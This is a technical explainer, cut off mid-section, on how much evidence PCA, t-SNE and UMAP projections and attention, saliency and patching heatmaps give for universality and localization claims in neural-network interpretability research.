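# Projection Plots and Heatmaps as Evidence About the Inside of AI Models

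## What do these plots show, and what is claimed from them?

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks present much of their evidence as pictures. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, which nobody can read directly, so researchers flatten the numbers into a scatter plot or colour a grid with them and look for a pattern. Some of the claims they draw from these pictures bear on AI safety. For example, they may claim that a finding about one model will carry over to the next, or that a kind of knowledge sits in particular layers, where developers could monitor or remove it. How far a picture supports such a claim depends on how researchers made the picture and how often the same pattern appears when the claim is false.

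### Inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the vector of numbers at one layer for one input is called an activation. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have a separate activation for every token at every layer.

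Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models compute, describes the main pathway through a transformer as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds two contributions to that vector, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every token a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to one, and the head mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP is a small block that transforms each token's vector separately.

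### Five kinds of picture

A projection plot shows activations as dots in two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the activations linearly onto the directions along which they vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that try to keep neighbouring points close together. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) presents PCA and UMAP plots of activations from two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa. Each LLaMa activation consists of 4,096 numbers. Across the middle layers, the outputs of attention and the MLPs fell into visibly separate regions.

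A saliency map is a heatmap over one input. It colours each pixel or token by its estimated importance to the output, which is often calculated from how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. As Barez and colleagues note, the map can identify an influential region of an image without showing how the model represents that region or what later layers do with it.

An attention heatmap shows the weights of one attention head as a grid, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. A similarity heatmap has a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the same model or another. Each cell shows how similar the two layers' representations of the same inputs are.

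A patching heatmap records the results of an experiment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model three times on a prompt, such as one asking where the Space Needle is. In the first run they stored all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored the stored activation at a single layer and token position. The colour of each cell shows how much probability the right answer, "Seattle", regains when they restore that one activation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. Each cell in that heatmap shows the effect of restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, so a bright cell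 is much less precise than it looks.

Of the five plots, only the patching heatmap shows what happened when someone changed an internal state. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, made to test whether the output changes as a claim predicts.

### Two kinds of claim

A universality claim holds that different models, or different training runs, learn the same internal structure. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in four vision models with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal and recognized the main difficulty, which is that a high correlation between units in two models does not show that the units do the same job. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would be active on many of the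 same photographs.

"The same structure" could also mean matching features, matching circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one computation) or a common algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely distinguish them. Barez and colleagues separate a weak form of universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They find less support for the strong form. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes an intermediate form, in which two training runs learn the same features but the directions that encode them agree only after one model's axes are rotated.

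The disagreement persists even in very small networks. One group reported that networks trained on identical data for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) then found equivalent geometry in such networks and concluded that universality might hold.

A localization claim holds that a concept or computation sits in a particular input region, unit, head, layer or position. The Space Needle experiment led Meng and colleagues to propose a well-known one, that GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject in the MLPs of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at that token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points,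 which is a large share for a single activation but less than half of the loss.

### From the picture to the claim

Between a pattern on the page and either kind of claim lie four steps, and each can fail while the earlier ones hold.

1. The pattern exists in the original high-dimensional data. Two dimensions cannot hold everything that 4,096 can, so every projection plot drops or distorts something. Ning and colleagues found that the activations at the first position of a text are far larger than the rest, and they warn that a few such outliers can hide whatever structure the other points have.
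2. Training put it there. The input text has a structure of its own, and so does the network's architecture, and either can produce a pattern before the model has learned anything. The usual check is a null model: a comparison system or dataset that is known to lack the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights or a dataset with shuffled labels.
3. The model uses it. An activation can contain information that never affects the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, counts it as a distinct type of error when researchers measure that a concept is decodable from a network and report that the network computes it.
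4. The pattern is shared between models, or confined to one place. A structure that one model relies on may be an accident of one training run. It may also have duplicates elsewhere in the same network. Barez and colleagues give the case of refusal: researchers found a single direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, which leaves open whether other structures in the model do the same work.

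A recent dispute about latent reasoning models shows how a pattern can partly support a claim. These models do their intermediate reasoning in activations, which they feed back in as input, instead of writing it out as text. Earlier researchers tested one such model, Coconut, on puzzles that require finding a route through a graph. They reported that, over successive latent steps, the model spread probability over several candidate nodes and then concentrated it on those that lead to the target. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

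Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. GPT-2 without the special training put almost no probability on the candidate nodes, so training did matter. But a control model trained on Coconut's curriculum without the feedback loop showed the same pattern, so the loop was not necessary to produce it. When the researchers deleted the latent steps from Coconut, accuracy on the graph puzzles fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

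That last result needs careful interpretation, because a network may use another route when researchers remove its usual one. Aswal and colleagues therefore also tried patching, and restoring the latent steps recovered essentially nothing on the graph puzzles. On arithmetic problems, however, deleting the latent steps cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The striking pattern came from the graph puzzles, where the latent steps contribute very little.

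### How much a picture should move a reader

The evidential weight of an observation is how much likelier the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out the rule for using it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

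Suppose a pattern appears in 95% of cases where the claim is true and in 60% of cases where it is false. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A reader who started at even odds should now hold odds of 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 61%, which is only a little above the 50% they started with. Now suppose researchers run the same analysis on null models and find the pattern only 5% of the time. If that rate is a fair guide to the cases where the claim is false, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the same reader should go from 50% to 95%.

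The figure of 95% was the same both times. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the pattern appears when the claim is false. A pattern that appeared in only 9.5% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones would also have a ratio of 19 and would be just as strong evidence when it did appear. *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, a supplement to the encyclopedia's entry, states the general point that the absolute size of a likelihood is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence. Papers that show only a pattern in a trained model leave out how often that pattern would appear if the claim were false.

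The result also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was beforehand. A reader who gave it a 10% chance would raise that to 68% with a ratio of 19, but only to 15% with a ratio of 1.6.

Several weak pictures can together provide strong evidence, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. It would take seven independent pictures with a ratio of 1.6 each to exceed one with a ratio of 19. But plots of the same activations are far from independent, so a PCA plot, a UMAP plot and a t-SNE plot of one layer may together provide little more evidence than one of them.

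"If the claim is false" is also ambiguous, because a claim can be false in several ways. In the Coconut case, the search-like pattern was good evidence that training had changed something, because plain GPT-2 lacked it. The same pattern was weak evidence that the feedback loop produced a search, because the model without the loop also had it, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. Comparison with a null model tests a claim against the alternative that model represents, and may provide no evidence about the others.

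### Finding hypotheses and testing them

Researchers use these plots in exploratory work, to look for patterns that deserve an explanation, and in confirmatory work, to test claims they already have. The study by Ning and colleagues is mostly exploratory, and it found a gap between attention and MLP outputs that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from the statistical framework it recommends. The problem arises when researchers use the figure that suggested a hypothesis as the evidence for it.

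Researchers have many possible plots to choose from. Ning and colleagues recorded activations at six points in each of LLaMa's 32 blocks, which gives 192 sets of activations. Each set can be plotted with PCA or UMAP, with different UMAP settings, and with or without rescaling the vectors or averaging them over tokens. In one analysis, they reduced the activations to six dimensions, plotted every pair of dimensions against each other, and printed all fifteen plots.

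Suppose a researcher makes fifteen views and prints only the best-looking one. If each view has a 5% chance of showing the pattern by accident, and the views are independent, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Even if a true claim guaranteed a good-looking view, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9. For a single view picked in advance, it would be 1 / 0.05, or 20. A reader who starts at even odds and doesn't know about the other fourteen views will therefore move to about 95%, when the evidence warrants 65% at most. Real views overlap, so the exact figure will differ, but selection still weakens the evidence.

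Confirmatory work avoids this by fixing the layer, method, settings and definition of the pattern in advance, then testing the idea on data that played no part in suggesting it. It can also use tests that don't rely on the original picture. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and checked which units responded, rotated images until one detector stopped responding and the next one started, and set a network's weights by hand to see whether their account of the mechanism would reproduce the behaviour. Any of these checks could have contradicted their account. When researchers can't avoid choosing among pictures, they should choose in the same way for the null model, so that the best of fifteen views of a trained network is compared with the best of fifteen views of a random one.

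## Can the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot be believed?

Points that share a cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are usually close neighbours in the original data. The plot is much less reliable for judging how far apart two clusters are, whether there is a real gap between them, and whether some points lie far from all the others. Both methods preserve each point's nearest neighbours as well as possible and discard most other information about distance.

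### How t-SNE makes a plot

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The algorithm converts the distances between data points into similarities, places a dot on the page for each point, and moves the dots until their similarities match the original ones as closely as possible.

For each point i, every other point j receives a share of similarity that falls with distance along a bell curve:

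p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ(i)²)

Here d is the distance in the original data and σ(i) is the width of the bell curve around i. The sum runs over every point k other than i, so the shares add up to one. The similarity of a pair, p(i,j), is the average of its two shares, divided by the number of points.

The user controls the widths of the bell curves through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. If all of a point's similarity were split equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be 30. The algorithm searches for a width for each point that gives the chosen perplexity, so the curves are narrow where the data are dense and wide where they are sparse. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look much the same in the plot.

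On the page, the similarity q(i,j) of two dots at distance e is proportional to 1 / (1 + e²). This curve has a much heavier tail than the bell curve exp(−e²), which falls to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 2.1, while 1 / (1 + e²) falls that far only at about 9.9. Points that are only moderately dissimilar therefore end up far apart on the page. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the heavy tail because two dimensions have too little room for all the points that lie at moderate distances in a high-dimensional space. The heavy tail also widens the gaps between groups.

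The algorithm then minimizes the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(i,j) × log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

Each term is multiplied by p, so separating two close neighbours raises the loss much more than putting two unrelated points side by side. The minimization works like a system of forces in which similar points attract each other and all points repel each other.

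Most implementations also use early exaggeration, which multiplies the attraction by a constant, typically 12, for the first few hundred steps. The dots gather into tight clumps that can still move past one another. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) describes a variant that applies the factor of 12 again at the end. On a million images of handwritten digits, the clusters contracted and became easier to tell apart. The images were the same, so the white space between clusters depends partly on an optimizer setting.

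### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph instead. They connect each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting n_neighbors, often 15. The edge to the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, and the weights of the others fall exponentially with the extra distance:

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the algorithm chooses σ for each point so that its weights add up to log₂(k). Because ρ is subtracted, an isolated point is attached to its nearest neighbour as strongly as a point in a dense cluster is to its own. UMAP then lays out the graph, pulling connected points together and pushing each point away from a few others picked at random.

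A low value of n_neighbors shows fine detail but tends to break the data into fragments, while a high value shows the broad arrangement but blurs the detail. The other main setting, min_dist, controls how tightly dots can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. When they sampled points uniformly at random from a cube, so that the data had no clusters, low values of n_neighbors still produced spurious structure. They compare this to people seeing constellations in the stars.

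The published description of UMAP's objective doesn't match what the software does. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) worked out the difference in *On UMAP's true loss function*. In the description, the repulsion between two points has a weight of 1 − w, which is close to 1 for almost every pair. But the software repels only m random points for each attraction, which reduces the average weight to about m × log₂(k) / n for n data points and k neighbours. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and 5 random points, that is 5 × 3.9 / 10,000, or about 0.002.

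Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on a flat ring of 1,000 points. The ring was already two-dimensional and they started UMAP from the correct layout, so ideally it would have changed nothing. Instead, it squeezed the ring's width almost to nothing. The same thing happened with real data on roundworm cells, where one cell type that spreads in two directions in a PCA plot became a thin thread in the UMAP plot. When they inverted the edge weights, the plot looked about as good as before. UMAP therefore uses little more than the list of which points are neighbours, and thin threads in its plots may come from the method.

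### When real clusters are sure to appear

t-SNE's popularity has a good mathematical justification. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that if the data contain round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE with early exaggeration will very probably show all of them. "Round" means that the distances within a cluster are concentrated around one typical value. "Well-separated" means that the squared distance between points in different clusters exceeds the typical squared distance within either cluster by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The plot "shows" a cluster if any two of the cluster's dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside it.

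t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are closer together than the radius of each cluster. For round Gaussian clouds in D dimensions, the distance needed between centres grows roughly as the fourth root of D, while the radius of each cloud grows as the square root. Suppose two clouds with unit variance have centres 30 units apart in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the LLaMa activations that Ning and colleagues plotted. Each cloud has a radius of about 64. Two points from the same cloud are typically about 90.5 apart and two from different clouds about 95.4, a difference of 5%. t-SNE can separate clouds that differ this little, though a projection onto random directions would blend them.

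Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball during early exaggeration. They also concluded that if clustered data produce k clusters in a strongly exaggerated plot, the data contain exactly k clusters. This argument assumes that the data are clustered, which is usually what someone reading a plot wants to find out.

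Even the positive results don't fully cover a typical published plot, because the proofs describe the dots at the end of early exaggeration, and the software then runs for many more steps without it. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found in numerical experiments that the plot at the end of early exaggeration can differ considerably from the final one. t-SNE can also fail to show clear clusters under reasonable settings. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) collected real datasets where this happened, and these datasets didn't satisfy the separation conditions in the proof.

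A visible cluster also need not have a gap around it in the data. Arora and colleagues proved that when two Gaussian clouds have the same centre but one is wider, t-SNE gathers most of the inner cloud into a visible cluster. A reader of the plot would probably assume that the two clouds are in different places.

### The same plot from barely clustered data

Whether a clustered plot implies clustered data is a separate question, and Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, answered it largely in the negative. Their main results rest on one property of the first formula above. Suppose someone adds the same constant C to every squared distance in the data. The numerator becomes

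exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−C / 2σ²)

Every term in the denominator gains the same extra factor, so the factor cancels and the shares don't change. This holds for any width σ, so the search for the right perplexity finds the same σ. The plot depends on the data only through these shares, so it doesn't change either.

For example, suppose a point has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther, but t-SNE gives each of them the same share as before.

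This property helps explain why t-SNE works well on noisy data. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores it. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They drew two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and as the dimension grew, all the distances became nearly equal while the plot barely changed. But because t-SNE ignores the amount that noise adds to every squared distance, the plot can't show how large that amount was.

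To measure what the plot leaves out, Bergam and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score of 0 means that they are hardly separated.

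Bergam and colleagues proved that any dataset with a positive cluster-separation score has "impostors", which are datasets with scores as close to zero as one likes that produce exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They also constructed a plot with a perfect score of 1 that can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Their impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells was much more weakly separated but produced a nearly indistinguishable plot. The match is no longer exact when the data are first reduced with PCA, as researchers often do, but datasets with very different degrees of separation still produced similar plots.

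Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so every point in an impostor dataset keeps the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on. The impostor of the blood-cell data therefore has the same groups as the original, in the sense that cells are closer to their own group than to others. Readers aren't misled if they conclude only that certain activations are each other's nearest neighbours. But the plot doesn't support the conclusion that two groups are far apart, or that a detector would have a wide margin between them, because the original dataset and its impostor are equally likely to produce this plot.

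Bergam and colleagues built a second example that is harder to defend against. They began with 200 points that were all the same distance from each other (a regular simplex), so the data had no clusters and no nearest neighbours. They then changed the squared distances by at most 1% and produced plots with very different shapes. They also proved that every plot t-SNE can settle on, for any dataset, can come from some dataset this close to a simplex. High-dimensional data are often close to a simplex, because distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

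However, the researchers chose these small changes deliberately, so the result shows that a misleading plot is possible, but not how often one occurs. Li and Mossel instead studied points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere. They proved that the layout that best meets t-SNE's own objective puts nearly all of these points in one tiny ball. Even if a reader enlarges the ball, most points have a close neighbour in the picture that was far away in the data. Such a plot would be uninformative, but it wouldn't necessarily show neat islands. Researchers have to run the same method on null models to find out how often islands appear by accident in a particular kind of data.

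### Single points and outliers

Small additions to the data can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, two random points are typically about 63 standard deviations apart, while each is only about 45 from the centre. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of the similarity that had held the clusters together. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

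t-SNE draws outliers too close to the other points. The similarities it assigns from each point to the others add up to one, however isolated the point is. To match those similarities, the plot has to place an outlier near some of the other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large t-SNE plot, the gap between an outlier and the rest can't exceed about 3.27 times the width of the rest, however far away the outlier was in the data. In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width.

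They showed the practical effect with a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, drawn from 284,807. Fifty of those sampled were fraudulent and were outliers by standard measures. A PCA plot kept most of the frauds separate, but a t-SNE plot mixed them in with ordinary transactions. This is a serious weakness of t-SNE for anyone searching activations for rare and unusual cases. Extreme points can dominate a PCA plot, as Ning and colleagues found with the first token of a text, but they are at least visible.

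Another experiment is closer to how these plots are used on language models. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, represented by 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points between the groups, equal to about 10% of the dataset, halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot. When they tried 1,100 far outliers, equal to about 50% of the dataset, the clusters looked as good as before, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that a third of the points were outliers.

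UMAP shares most of these faults. In the same experiments, the blood cells and their impostor gave similar UMAP plots, but the clusters changed position, so UMAP ignores an added constant only approximately. The slightly altered simplexes again produced very different plots. UMAP was less sensitive to a single central point, but several such points could change the clusters significantly. It also pulled outliers in, often placing them deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

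### Starting positions, repeated runs and noise

Both algorithms search for a good arrangement step by step, and the result depends on where the dots start. Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on points along a simple line in three dimensions, starting the dots at random positions. The line became tangled, and later steps couldn't untangle it.

UMAP normally starts from a rough map that it computes from the neighbour graph, and many users believe it arranges clusters better overall than t-SNE does. Kobak and Linderman (2021) attributed this advantage to the starting map. When they gave t-SNE a similarly informative one, it also preserved more of the large-scale structure. Comparing the two methods with their usual starting maps therefore partly measures the effect of those maps.

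The amount a layout changes between random starts varies. In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this change for a version of t-SNE for graphs. After they aligned the layouts as well as possible, the typical change was 17–27% of the layout's radius. They removed this variation by using the same starting positions for every setting they compared. Researchers can take the same simple precaution when they want to know whether a change in perplexity or in the data moved a cluster.

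*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets, all with default settings. The plots hardly changed between runs for some datasets but changed a great deal for others. On a dataset of three-dimensional circles, the number of apparent clusters differed from run to run, so two analysts with identical data and settings could have reported different numbers.

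A pattern can appear in every run and still be an accident of the sample. The same researchers ran UMAP 1,000 times on one set of points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which is a single smooth cloud. The median of all the runs was almost identical to one run, and it showed areas of higher and lower density that were only sampling noise. These areas persisted because every run used the same sample. Repeating the algorithm tests how much the picture depends on the random seed, but detecting sampling noise requires varying the data as well.

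They therefore added a little random noise to the data before each run, aligned the resulting plots and took the median position of each point. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the spurious structure without much effect on the usual quality scores. Adding more noise, or leaving out part of the data in each run, generally improved the large-scale arrangement but reduced local detail. A cluster that remains after this procedure is less likely to be an accident of the sample. It could still be an impostor in the sense above, with correct neighbours but exaggerated gaps.

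### Measuring the quality of a projection

Researchers often support a plot with a numerical score. Three common scores compare the k nearest neighbours of each point in the data with its k nearest neighbours on the page:

- Trustworthiness falls when the plot creates false neighbours. For each dot that is among the k nearest on the page but not in the data, the penalty is the number of places by which it missed the true list.
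- Continuity falls when the plot separates true neighbours. It is the same calculation with the data and the page exchanged.
- Neighbour recall is the fraction of each point's k true neighbours that are still among its k nearest on the page.

Trustworthiness has the formula

T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

where r is the rank of a false neighbour in the original data and the sum runs over all false neighbours of all points. The scale is generous. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 points and k is 50, and that the 50 dots nearest to each point on the page are really its 51st to 100th neighbours. Every one of the 50 is false, so neighbour recall is zero. But the average penalty is only 25.5 places out of thousands, and trustworthiness comes to 0.997. No real plot would be wrong in such a regular way, but the example shows why a score above 0.99 can coexist with many wrong neighbours.

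Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour recall use only the order of the distances. A dataset and its impostor have the same order and the same plot, so they get the same scores, however different their real separation is. The scores are also weak at detecting false gaps. If a plot cuts one continuous cloud into two islands and leaves everything else in place, it creates hardly any false neighbours, so trustworthiness stays near 1. It separates true neighbours only along the cut, so continuity and recall fall slightly, because they are averages over all points.

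High average scores also do not imply a stable layout. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that, on resampled data, t-SNE and UMAP had similar average trustworthiness, but distances varied substantially more in the UMAP plots.

Biologists have argued publicly about these measures because they widely use t-SNE and UMAP plots to display the gene activity of single cells. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter presented evidence that such plots greatly distort distances and often misrepresent neighbours and clusters. They also forced cell data into the shape of an elephant and argued that the usual plots were just as arbitrary. In *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room* (2024), Lause, Berens and Kobak agreed that the plots don't preserve high-dimensional distances, but argued that Chari and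 Pachter had judged them arbitrary by using inadequate measures. The t-SNE and UMAP plots did much better than the elephant on measures of how well a plot preserves neighbours and known cell types.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than the titles suggest. The reply gives good reasons to use the plots to find groups of similar cells, but it doesn't show that the plots are reliable evidence of how far apart the groups are or how sharply they divide.

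Conclusions drawn from these plots can matter outside the laboratory. The All of Us research programme, which aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, published a UMAP plot of genetic data coloured by the volunteers' self-reported race. The colours formed what looked like distinct clusters. Critics objected that the figure oversimplified genetic ancestry and falsely implied that race is biologically determined. According to the ensembles study, the sharp boundaries are an artefact of UMAP. Neighbour scores wouldn't have shown whether the boundaries were real, because a plot can place each person beside genetically similar people and still split gradual variation into separate clusters.

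### When t-SNE and UMAP agree

Researchers sometimes argue that a pattern must be real because two different algorithms show it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three long numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on the sum of the column above it and on the carry from the columns to the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A UMAP plot of the model's last-layer activations showed ten regions, one for each output digit. Within each region, the activations formed thinner strands according to the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that activations with the same column sum lie along continuous paths that run from one digit's region to the next as the carry increases.

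A t-SNE plot showed the same regions and strands as the UMAP plot. Wen and colleagues call this agreement strong evidence that the structure is intrinsic to the activations. The PCA plot showed the digit regions but not the strands. They also report trustworthiness scores of 0.9953 for UMAP, 0.9907 for t-SNE and 0.8633 for PCA.

The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the two methods work in similar ways and can make the same mistakes. Both start from each point's nearest neighbours, adjust for local density, and arrange the dots by attraction and repulsion. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) places them on a single spectrum, where they differ mainly in the strength of the repulsion. Both also gave misleading pictures of the same altered simplexes. Linderman and Steinerberger raised a similar concern about t-SNE and spectral clustering, which groups points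 using a neighbour graph. They showed that t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering during strong early exaggeration, and warned against using one to verify the other.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that t-SNE and UMAP each show a certain pattern 95% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. One plot then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. If the two methods' errors were independent, two agreeing plots would have a ratio of about 10. But suppose t-SNE also shows the pattern in 90% of the cases where UMAP shows it falsely. Both then show a false pattern 27% of the time, and the combined ratio is about 3.3, so the second plot adds almost no evidence.

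Agreement between the two plots still makes some explanations less likely. UMAP tends to squeeze broad regions into threads, so thin strands in a UMAP plot are especially open to doubt. Squeezing is a less likely explanation when the strands also appear in the t-SNE plot, because t-SNE has stronger repulsion. The colours are also evidence, because neither algorithm received the carry values. If activations with the same carry lie together, the activations must contain information related to the carry. The ten digit regions are less surprising. The model settles on its next token in the last layer, so we would expect ten groups of activations there when it is about to write one of ten digits.

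Wen and colleagues have better evidence than the agreement. They measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions and compared them with the carry potential, which is the carry before rounding down. For example, if the columns to the right contribute 1.51, the carry potential is 1.51 and the carry is 1. Along the proposed paths, the distance from a reference group of activations changed in step with the carry potential, except near the point where the digits wrap round from 9 to 0. This result involves no projection, so the faults of t-SNE and UMAP can't explain it. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, also recovered the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%.

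If the model estimates the carry potential with some noise, it should make most of its errors when the potential is close to a whole number, and it did. A curve based on this idea fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80. This supports the noisy-carry account, but the calculation uses only the sums and the model's answers, so the curve would fit equally well if the activations had a different shape.

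Their intervention is harder to interpret. On one path, they pushed activations along the line from the centre of a group with output 4 and carry 1 to the centre of a group with output 5 and carry 2. The answer changed as predicted. Of four example activations, the two near the boundary switched with a smaller push than the two far from it, as expected. But the column sum is fixed on this path, so the carry and the output digit change together. Pushing a last-layer activation towards the typical activation for "5" should make the model more likely to write "5" whether or not the model represents a continuous carry. An intervention in an earlier layer would be a stricter test.

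Wen and colleagues used two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, to find and correct digits that were inconsistent with the probes' outputs. This raised the accuracy per digit from 86.26% to 89.56%. When the model writes a wrong digit, then, its activations often contain the information needed for the right one. A simpler method, which replaced the digit with the output of a probe trained on the correct answers, reached 89.13%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the proposed geometry. Wen and colleagues note that their evidence, which combines UMAP plots with probes, doesn't identify the circuit that performs the addition.

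## Does a circle or curve in a projection reveal how the model computes?

A circle or curve in a projection plot shows which activations resemble each other, but it rarely shows how a network computes its answer. Smooth shapes also appear in random data, and two networks with the same circle can use it differently. Most evidence about shapes comes from PCA plots. UMAP and t-SNE distort shapes too much to be reliable here, so Ning and colleagues used PCA alone to study how activations change with a token's position in a text.

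### How PCA makes a plot

Suppose X is a table with one row for each of n activations and one column for each coordinate. PCA turns it into a plot in four steps:

1. Centering: subtract the average activation from every row.
2. Covariance: compute C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Each entry of C measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Eigenvectors: find the unit vectors v for which Cv = λv. These vectors are the principal components. They are at right angles to each other, and λ is the variance of the data along v.
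4. Projection: sort the components from the largest λ to the smallest and plot each centred activation x at the position (x·v₁, x·v₂).

The explained variance of a component is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs. For example, suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The first component lies along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and has λ = 9, and the second has λ = 1. The first component therefore explains 90% of the variance.

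Each axis of a PCA plot is a fixed weighted sum of the original coordinates, which makes the plot easier to check than a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Researchers can plot new activations, or activations from a null model, on the same axes. They can also shift an activation along an axis and see whether the model's output changes. PCA has no random starting position or setting like perplexity, although researchers still choose whether to centre and rescale the data.

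A PCA projection also can't increase a distance. If two dots are 10 units apart in the plot, their activations are at least 10 units apart in the original space. If two dots are close together, their activations may still be far apart along directions that the plot omits. The explained variance indicates how much variation the plot omits in total.

PCA uses only the covariance, so very different datasets can have the same components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

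### Smooth curves from a random walk

In a random walk, a point takes each step in a random direction that doesn't depend on its earlier steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a path when it has many steps and the space has far more dimensions than steps. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

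(1/k) × cos(πkt/n)

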